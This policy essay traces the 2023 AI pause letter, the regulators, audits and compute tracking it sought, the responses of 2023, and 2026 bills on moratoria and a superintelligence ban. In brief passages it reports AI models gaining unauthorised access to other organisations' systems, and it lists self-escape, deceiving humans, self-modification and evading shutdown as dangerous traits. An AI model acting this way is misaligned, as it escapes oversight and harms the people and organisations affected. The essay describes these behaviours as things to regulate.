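# Building Public AI Governance During a Pause in AI Development

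## What the 2023 pause letter asked governments and developers to build

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to training the most powerful AI systems, while other AI research and existing products continue. The best-known proposal for one came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI's open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also asked developers to help policymakers build the public side of AI governance, including a regulator, a way to track computing power, audits and liability rules, little of which existed at the time.

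Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A copy of the letter from 5 May gives 27,565. Those numbers are weak evidence of support for any particular institution. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI said its staff wrote the text in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and that the other signatories had no part in drafting it. Some of the early names were also false, because the letter leaked onto social media before FLI had a working way to verify signatories.

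### Training runs, compute and GPT-4

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called its parameters. Developers start with arbitrary values, feed the program huge quantities of text, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the values a little at a time so that the program's predictions improve. A training run is the computation that produces a model in this way or substantially improves one. A frontier training run is one intended to produce a model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

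All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the computing power that performs it is usually called "compute". The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Engineers describe a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by how many FLOP it performs each second (FLOP/s). The size of a run is the number of chips times the speed each one sustains times how long they work. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 230 trillion FLOP/s perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 100 days.

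That is also roughly what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates for GPT-4. OpenAI had released the model on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter, without saying how much compute it had used. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the policy brief FLI published on 12 April to follow up the letter, used an earlier estimate by an Epoch researcher. According to that estimate, GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next largest model, Google's Minerva, and about 70 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-3. Training at this scale took thousands of specialised chips running for months, so very few companies could do it.

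Although the worry is about what a model can do, nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a rule that applies before training needs a quantity that can be known beforehand, such as training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the practical case for compute. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it in advance, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to confirm the figure. The technical case rests on what researchers call scaling laws. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that bigger training runs brought such consistent gains over several years that people began to speak of laws. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) states more exactly that a model's loss, meaning its error on the prediction task, falls predictably as training compute rises.

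FLI used this reasoning when people objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no definition. Its FAQ calls the total computation in a training run "a good proxy for how powerful it is" and suggests that a pause could cover runs above some threshold, but gives no figure. A later white paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), also uses a compute threshold to trigger a pause, arguing that tests of dangerous abilities cannot account for every risk a model might pose.

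Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and it has become rougher since 2023. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run and not the experiments that led up to it. Developers can also increase a model's capability after training by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times before it answers. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 taxonomy of inference-time governance, gives the illustrative example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that does this extra work.

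GPT-4 no longer marks the frontier. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete that many in a month. Epoch AI's list of large models puts Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above GPT-4. In 2023, FLI said its call concerned "a very small pool of actors", but the same threshold would cover many more today.

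### Two tracks, seven public systems

FLI wanted two kinds of work done during the training pause. In the first, laboratories and independent experts would jointly write and adopt shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols. Under the letter, systems that follow the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard of proof borrowed from criminal law. This is far stricter than the precedent the letter cites in a footnote, the OECD's AI principles, which call only for systems that pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

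The other track was to run "in parallel". Here developers "must work with policymakers" to speed up the building of governance systems, and the letter lists seven as a minimum:

1. New and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI.
2. Oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large pools of computing power.
3. Provenance and watermarking systems. Provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from, and a watermark is a mark embedded in content or in a model. FLI wanted them both for telling real material from synthetic and for tracing leaked models.
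4. A robust system of auditing and certification, in which outside bodies examine models and attest that they meet a standard.
5. Liability for harm that AI causes.
6. Public funding for technical research on AI safety.
7. Well-resourced institutions for coping with the economic and political disruption that AI will bring.

The tracks differ in who can finish them. A handful of companies could in principle agree on protocols among themselves, but a regulator needs a statute, a budget and staff, which no laboratory can supply. The letter sets no standard for completing the second track. FLI's favourite precedent, cited in its FAQ, also fits the first track better. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA met with government experts to prohibit some experiments and write rules for the rest. Asilomar is evidence that researchers can stop and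 agree on safe practice, but much weaker evidence that a stop leads to a new public authority.

### From the letter to the brief

*Policymaking in the Pause* turned the one-sentence list into a 14-page brief. It also has seven items, but they are not the same seven.

| The letter's system (March 2023) | The brief's recommendation (April 2023) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulatory authorities dedicated to AI | 3. Establish capable AI agencies at national level | FLI adopts an existing blueprint for the agency's powers |
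| 2. Oversight and tracking of capable systems and computing power | 2. Regulate access to computational power | Tracking becomes a condition: a risk assessment before access to large amounts of compute |
| 3. Provenance and watermarking, for content and for leaked models | 5. Prevent and track model leaks; 7. Develop standards for AI-generated content and recommendations | One item becomes two |
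| 4. Auditing and certification | 1. Mandate third-party auditing and certification | Moves to first place and becomes compulsory before deployment |
| 5. Liability for AI-caused harm | 4. Establish liability for AI-caused harm | Strict liability for some developers |
| 6. Public funding for safety research | 6. Expand technical AI safety research funding | Adds research areas and a minimum share of resources at any national AI laboratory |
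| 7. Institutions for economic and political disruption | None | Dropped |

Separating leaks from content made sense because the two problems have little in common except the word "watermark". A mark inside a model helps its owner show that a copy is stolen, while a provenance record attached to a photograph helps viewers judge whether the photograph is real. The seventh recommendation also added a risk the letter never mentioned, that an AI adviser might quietly favour its maker's interests when it recommends a flight or a drug.

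The audience also changed, though less visibly. The letter told developers to work with policymakers. The brief tells governments what to require, and brings in industry only in the closing pages, as one of several groups whose efforts the plan will need. Most of the verbs became stronger to match. The letter called for "oversight and tracking" of computing power, but the brief asks governments to "regulate access" to it, which would let them refuse access as well as monitor use.

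### The missing seventh system

The letter gives less than a sentence to institutions for "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy)". The brief also warns that advanced AI could destabilise labour markets and political institutions, but it doesn't recommend a body to deal with either. The economic institutions could include agencies that measure job losses, support and retrain the people affected, and raise the money to do so. Measurement would have to come early, because the evidence still conflicts. In July 2026, Semafor's *Debatable* cited a Stanford analysis in which early-career jobs in AI-exposed fields fell by 4.8% in a year, and a study by the finance company Ramp in which firms that used AI grew their workforces by 10.2% over the two years after adoption. Both can be true, since the firms that adopt AI may be ones that were growing anyway. It is less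 clear what the political institutions would be. They might include stronger election authorities or some check on the power of a few companies, which would fit the letter's complaint that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The brief's standards for marking AI-generated content would help protect the shared facts on which voters rely, but they would not create an institution with staff and a budget.

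Proposals in the US Congress have since taken up the economic half. In March 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026). According to the *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office, the commission's ten voting members would have $5.25 million and 13 months to agree on recommendations about education, retraining, unemployment insurance and tax, and the commission would dissolve 120 days after its final report. It would be a study group, useful for deciding what to build. Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), from July, comes closer to FLI's wording. It would set up a board in the Labor Department and a fund in the Treasury to pay for retraining, support services such as child care, better labour statistics, and grants to employers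 that keep or redeploy staff. Workers would not have to prove that AI was the main cause of their trouble, which is sensible because that is hard to show. The money would come from ending bonus depreciation for AI data centres, a tax rule that lets firms deduct the cost of equipment early. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, but object that it would complicate the tax code. The fund would expire after five years, and Congress would still have to appropriate what it spends. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes rival bills from the same months, including longer unemployment benefits when joblessness is high and taxes on AI use. On 18 November 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) still listed both the fund and the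 commission as proposals in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January 2027. Neither bill would create an institution to deal with the disruption to democracy that the letter singled out.

### How much FLI claimed for six months

FLI's FAQ concedes that building all this "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but says the letter and the proposed pause could channel political will towards it. The brief says its recommendations "may not be fully achievable within a six month window", but that a pause would hold "the moving target still" while policymakers laid foundations.

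The brief also offers its recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call", and FLI expected governance work to continue long after any pause had ended. This is hard to reconcile with the brief's conclusion, which calls a pause "necessary to mobilize the instruments of public policy". If legislators can set up a regulator while training continues, a pause is helpful but not necessary, and if they can't, nobody will be able to follow the recommendations in time without one. FLI could probably defend the more modest claim that the institutions are worth having either way, and that a pause makes them more likely to be in place before the systems they are meant to govern.

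### Who orders it, who checks it, what ends it

The letter asks the laboratories to start the pause themselves. If they cannot do so quickly, it says, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". It does not specify how quickly the laboratories must act, which governments should step in, or under what law. More recent bills are specific on this point. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's summary.

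FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but it also did not say who would verify it. The obvious way to verify a pause is to track large pools of computing power, but the tracking system is the second item on the list of things to build during the pause. A pause in the spring of 2023 would therefore have had to begin on trust, or on whatever evidence the companies chose to publish.

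FLI's three documents differ on when the pause should end. The FAQ describes a pause "for 6 months", while the letter asks for at least six. The brief says that laboratories should stop until they have protocols ensuring that their systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but it does not say who would determine this. None of the three makes the end of the pause depend on the public institutions. By contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks.

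## How lawmakers, companies and critics responded in 2023

Few people in government or at the leading laboratories supported FLI's pause in 2023, but many wanted some of the institutions FLI had asked for. By the end of September, the head of OpenAI had asked Congress for a licensing agency, two senators had outlined one, and the European Parliament had added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its draft AI law. They disagreed about whether the regulator should be a new body and whether it should govern models or how people use them.

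### Britain and the European Union

The UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) on 29 March, a week after the date on FLI's letter. The policy was not a reply to FLI, since ministers had set out an earlier version in 2022, but it went directly against the first item on FLI's list. It left AI to existing regulators, such as those for finance, medical devices and data protection. Each would apply five principles in its own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The government argued that a new AI regulator for all sectors would "introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of regulators who already knew their industries.

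Ministers planned no legislation at first. They expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without one. A central government team would watch for new risks and coordinate the regulators, partly because companies had complained that the existing patchwork of rules was confusing. The framework gave people harmed by AI no new rights or routes to compensation.

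The government reasoned that risk depends on how AI is used. A chatbot that summarises a long article is much less dangerous than the same chatbot giving medical advice, so it makes little sense to assign one level of risk to the technology. The government also wanted regulators to consider what would be lost by not using AI, for example in health care. These are good arguments about products, but they are less helpful for governing training runs, as FLI wanted to do. A training run belongs to no sector, and a finance or medical regulator has little reason to look at a model until someone uses it in finance or medicine.

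In 2023, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, a law built around specific high-risk uses. On 17 April, the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the Act joined colleagues from several political groups in a public appeal, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), the 12 signatories wrote that rules for high-risk uses needed to be complemented. They promised to put rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", large models that other people can adapt to many purposes, into the Act. They also asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. The signatories wanted companies to be more open with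 regulators and invited democratic countries to think about systems of oversight, but they did not propose a new authority.

The members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act shared "some of the concerns" in FLI's letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that AI needed political attention. Fox News reported that Dragoș Tudorache, one of their two leaders, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist". FLI's main request had been to stop training, so the members were agreeing with a much weaker version of it. Their appeal is still some of the best evidence that FLI influenced a particular law, because they cited the letter and could change the Act's text. But FLI was not the only influence. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted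 that a group of prominent AI experts had already asked the EU to widen its rules. In June, Parliament voted for a version of the Act that put duties on the developers of foundation models.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May

A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had signed FLI's letter; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. FLI sent a memorandum for the record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records Senator Richard Durbin saying he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

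| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Yes, to license work above a set level of capability | Yes, at Cabinet level, and perhaps an international agency too | No at first, though she later accepted that one might be useful |
| What government should regulate | The most capable models | Products, before and after wide release | Specific uses, most strictly the riskiest |
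| Main checks | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits | Outside scientific review, and a power to recall products | Impact assessments, and disclosure of training data and performance |
| Six-month pause | Opposed | Signed the letter, but thought a pause unrealistic | Doubted that it was practical |

As described, Altman's plan was close to FLI's. His agency would license developers and could revoke their licences. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and experts independent of both the company and the agency would check the results. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest, although legislators would have to move it as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a threshold based on capabilities,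 such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. This would be more accurate but harder to apply before training.

He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was not meant for what models could do in 2023. He had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. An agency built to his design might therefore have had little to license when it opened, so his support for it was a smaller concession by OpenAI than it might seem. There is still a case for building the agency early, since agencies take time to hire and learn.

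Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level organisation because there were many risks to address, a lot of information to follow, and technical experts to coordinate. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines before companies can sell them. A developer would present a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Qualified outsiders would then judge it. He worried most about companies giving a system to 100 million people without external review. He suggested that a release to one million or ten million people could expose problems while there was still time to fix them.

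Montgomery called IBM's approach "precision regulation". When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the United States should have an agency for the technology, she replied, "I don't think so." She told Senator Chris Coons that she didn't want to slow action on present risks when existing agencies already had authority in their fields. Coons objected that those agencies lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Later, Senator Cory Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked if she could imagine a specialised body for AI as well. She answered, "Oh, absolutely." By the end of the morning, the disagreement was more about what to do first than about whether a new body could be useful.

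Hirono questioned how a regulator would sort models by use under IBM's plan, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. A law about uses can still punish the person who commits the fraud, but it can't easily make the developer test whether the tool can help with fraud before millions of people have it.

Two senators doubted that a new agency would work. Josh Hawley said agencies "usually get captured" by the interests they regulate, and instead proposed a new federal right of action that would let people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law leaves some questions open, such as how to treat misinformation produced in bulk. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee and had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and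 scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them."

### Why the pause found no takers in the room

Hawley asked each witness about the pause. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, that it was not training GPT-5, and that it had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI was therefore about to do roughly what the letter asked, but for its own reasons and with nobody checking. Altman still rejected a "calendar-clock pause" because he did not know what would happen after the six months. He wanted audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He expected OpenAI to need to stop at some point because it had found something it didn't understand, but he didn't say how it would recognise that point.

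His objection works well against a pause with a fixed end date, but less well against one that lasts until a regulator exists. It also applies to his own alternative, since no law set the standards he preferred and no public body was responsible for enforcing them.

Hawley then asked Montgomery whether a pause in development wouldn't help people develop safety standards, which is the argument FLI's two tracks depend on. Montgomery said she was not sure how practical a pause would be and that companies should prioritize safety protocols. Neither she nor anyone else said whether a pause would help if it were practical.

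Booker said "Nobody's pausing," and one reason he gave was that no enforcement body existed. This is a fair description of May 2023, but it is also a reason to build the second half of FLI's proposal. Blumenthal cited foreign competition, saying that the rest of the world would not wait and that he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign". An American regulator could not have solved that problem alone.

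Marcus agreed with Booker, although he had signed the letter. He said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", as a way to draw attention to the problem and to research on trustworthy AI. He favored letting research continue but delaying the wide release of new systems until their developers had good safety cases.

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio gave a more institutional reason for signing the letter. AI progress had sped up unexpectedly, and he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Laws and regulatory frameworks take time, so he argued that governance had to speed up too. He wanted more transparency and oversight, international treaties, and public money for AI in neglected areas such as health and climate research. Asked whether six months was enough, he compared the pause to climate policy, where partial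 efforts are worth making even when they fall short. This comparison supports taking some action, but it doesn't show what legislators could achieve in six months.

Bengio also suggested why companies ask for regulation, which had puzzled Durbin. He said ChatGPT had given an advantage to less cautious firms, and he suspected that many people in the industry hoped for rules that would bind everyone equally. He pointed to the control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War as a precedent. That example is encouraging, but the controls took years to develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, 12 years after the first bombs, and countries signed the main non-proliferation treaty in 1968.

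### Designs for a regulator

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international body modelled on the IAEA. Their post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), concerned future systems far more capable than those on sale. The body would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies could start following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. OpenAI wanted developers below the threshold to be able to work without licences or audits.

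In the post, OpenAI's leaders also suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. This proposal was closer to a pause than Altman's testimony suggested. FLI's letter had quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of the compute they used to create new models, and had replied, "That point is now." Both organisations thought a limit might become necessary, but they disagreed about when. OpenAI's leaders also argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

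In July, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan for national governments, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They argued that such models are difficult to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities can spread once a model leaks or others copy it.

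They proposed to build regulation from three parts:

- **Standards.** Experts from government, industry and elsewhere would work out what frontier developers should have to do. The paper suggested a starting set: assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, decide on release according to the risks found, and keep watching afterwards.
- **Visibility.** Developers would register and report to regulators, so that officials know what companies are building and how.
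- **Compliance.** Government would make sure that developers follow the standards. It could begin with voluntary certification, give a supervisory authority the power to impose penalties, or require a licence to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one.

A licensing office would need standards to judge applications against and enough visibility into AI development to know who ought to apply. Anderljung and his colleagues regarded self-regulation as a useful first step but not a substitute for government regulation, and they acknowledged that a badly designed licence could slow innovation or entrench big companies. Their proposals did not depend on a pause, since standards and reporting could begin while companies went on training models. However, their paper does not show that regulators would be ready before the next generation of models arrived.

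On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley released their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). It proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, and licensed developers would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern their data and report harmful incidents. Unlike the agency in Altman's testimony, this body would have existing models to license from the start.

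The framework also included Hawley's alternative, which was to let individuals sue AI companies. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect these companies. The senators proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff to guard against capture, and they asked for watermarks on AI-generated fakes. Their short outline covered much of FLI's list without any pause. But it was not yet a bill, and it gave the oversight body no budget, the weakness Blumenthal had warned about in May.

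### What the critics wanted

The sharpest early criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models, and answered the letter in a statement on 31 March 2023. They thought it directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from companies that were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They still wanted laws that would require developers to document and disclose their training data and model designs, make synthetic media recognisable, and hold developers responsible for what their systems do. They said they agreed with FLI on provenance and watermarking.

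The critics had a substantive case, because a rule that starts above GPT-4 exempts every product that was harming anyone in March 2023. The letter also gave the laboratories a leading part in writing the safety protocols, even though it portrayed them as reckless. An agency could in principle handle both present and future harms, and Bengio, who signed the letter, also called the shorter-term risks "much more tangible". But a regulator with limited staff has to choose, and one that only examines models above a compute threshold will never see a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. In April, Gebru joined other researchers in a brief from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. The brief urged the EU to keep general-purpose AI inside the AI Act, and FLI wanted much the same law for different reasons.

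Other critics thought a pause would be unenforceable or harmful. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, argued that nobody could realistically implement a moratorium unless governments stepped in, and that it would be terrible policy for governments to halt a technology they did not understand. A voluntary pause would also give laboratories that ignored it a six-month advantage over those that complied if nobody could check who was still training. Neither problem is a reason not to build a regulator.

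Researchers who publish their models openly saw the regulator as the danger. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. He argued that developers can't guarantee that nobody will misuse such a model, so a regulator who insists on that guarantee can only get it by keeping the model from the public. A few companies and governments would then have full access to a very powerful tool while everyone else had a restricted version, and outsiders could no longer study the full version or build defences. Like IBM and the British government, Howard preferred to regulate how models are used.

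OpenAI relied on the licensing threshold to protect open-source developers and start-ups, which Altman told the senators he did not want to stop. The threshold protects open research only while open models remain below it. Once they cross it, the regulator must either exempt them, which weakens the rule, or require a licence that few volunteers could obtain. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, proposed a different public institution. In a March petition, it asked governments to fund an international supercomputing centre, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory, where researchers could train large open models and study their safety.

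### The view after six months

In September, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a debate on whether to advocate a pause. Many contributors shared FLI's concern about catastrophic risk, so they could argue about how to reduce it. Nora Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), argued that safety researchers learn by working with capable models, that a pause in some countries would push development to less careful ones, and that chips would keep improving during a pause, so capability could jump when it ended. Holly Elmore, in *The case for AI advocacy to the public* (2023), responded to the worry that campaigning would undermine quieter work with officials. She thought public pressure would widen the range of policies politicians would consider.

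In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause might require something like a world government with intrusive powers to stop people everywhere from training models. A few companies could observe a six-month pause by agreement, but a pause of decades would need institutions far stronger than any on FLI's list, and these would bring dangers of their own.

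On 21 September, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its own assessment, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). FLI said the letter had started "the global conversation about AI risk" and noted that since March the EU had strengthened its draft law, Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. It did not claim that any laboratory had paused. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had signed the letter, said he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded.

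It is uncertain how much of this FLI caused. The European Parliament members cited its letter, and Hawley raised it at the hearing. But the EU had been working on its Act before the letter appeared, and Hawley told the witnesses that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". ChatGPT might have prompted much of the same activity without the letter. FLI also cited polling figures, including that 80% of Americans don't trust AI companies to regulate themselves and that majorities in both parties want a federal oversight agency. Its statement didn't name the pollsters or give the questions. Even if the figures are accurate, they show support for a regulator rather than for a pause.

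FLI conceded that most of the work remained. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said leaders needed the legal and technical ability to steer and halt AI development, and that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". FLI again asked for registration of large amounts of computing power, a rigorous auditing process, and licences that developers would get only by proving their systems safe. Danielle Allen, a Harvard political scientist who had signed the letter, was encouraged by how quickly public officials had begun to act. Marcus was much less satisfied, saying "No new laws have passed." The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July, but there was no binding US duty to report large training runs until President Biden's executive order of 30 October, just over seven months after the letter.

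## How a pause would start, what it would stop and when it would end

A six-month pause starting on the date of FLI's letter would have ended on 22 September 2023, more than five weeks before the US first required reports of large training runs. Two bills that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026 would make the end of a pause depend on new laws or a new regulator rather than a fixed date. Both bills would also stop different activities from those the letter asked laboratories to stop.

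| | FLI's letter (March 2023) | AI Data Center Moratorium Act (March 2026) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the pause | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | Congress | Congress |
| What stops | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Training or changing systems at or above 10²⁵ operations, and releasing new ones |
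| Exit condition | At least six months pass | Congress passes certain laws and expressly ends the moratorium | A new department is fully staffed and has set rules |
| Who checks | Not specified | Department of Energy | The new department |

### Stopping construction until Congress legislates

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026, S. 4214) on 25 March and quoted FLI's letter in its findings. The bill covers sites that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site that has a capacity above 20 megawatts and uses the densely powered racks or liquid cooling that AI hardware tends to need. Construction would stop on the day the bill became law, and so would upgrades to existing sites.

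Under the bill, a company could still finish any training run it had planned for chips already in place. Training could continue even at the data centre in Lee's 2025 calculation, which could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. The bill would slow the growth of compute, which would eventually limit the size of training runs.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws requiring federal officials to review and approve AI products before release. The laws would also have to ensure that workers share in the economic gains and that AI does not displace them. New data centres would have to create union jobs, receive no subsidies, avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and have the consent of the communities they affect. Finally, Congress would have to state expressly in one of the laws that the moratorium is over.

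Most of this has little to do with the dangers of powerful models. Conditions about jobs and electricity may win over unions and environmental groups that would not campaign for an AI regulator. But they also mean that setting up a regulator would not be enough to end the moratorium.

### Stopping advanced AI until a department has rules

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill was still in committee in November, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

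The pause would start immediately, according to the sponsors' summary as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half the number used to train GPT-4. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

Above the threshold, this pause is much broader than FLI's. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model.) FLI asked laboratories only to stop training, so they could have released finished models throughout its six months. The ban on modification could prevent safety repairs, because developers often correct a model's dangerous behaviour by training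 it further. Unless the law made an exception for repairs, a company that found a serious flaw in a model already on sale would have to leave the flaw in place or withdraw the model.

During the pause, the government would set up a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use. It could also order a company to change or disable a dangerous system, or disconnect it from the internet.

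After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter, a form of licence, from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes. The plan is the most useful check for a regulator worried about the training of models, because officials could object before the developer had paid for and created the model.

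The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, uses only "exceeds" and refers to "most domains" instead of a broad range of tasks. Without "match", the definition no longer covers AI that is merely as capable as people. It still covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities.

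The permanent ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. HK01, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Some existing models might qualify. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in 2026 that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. On a strict reading, those models would be banned rather than paused until their developers removed the dangerous ability under the department's supervision.

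Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could individuals acting outside a company. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation, assets and intellectual property, and the government could force it to dissolve, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". These penalties are severe enough to deter a large company, but prosecutors would need clear definitions to use them, and "deceive humans" is not clearly defined.

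### Who gains from delay

A fixed term is easy to apply because everybody knows when it ends and no official has to judge whether the work is complete. But a developer that dislikes regulation only has to slow the negotiations for six months, and then it can resume training under the old rules.

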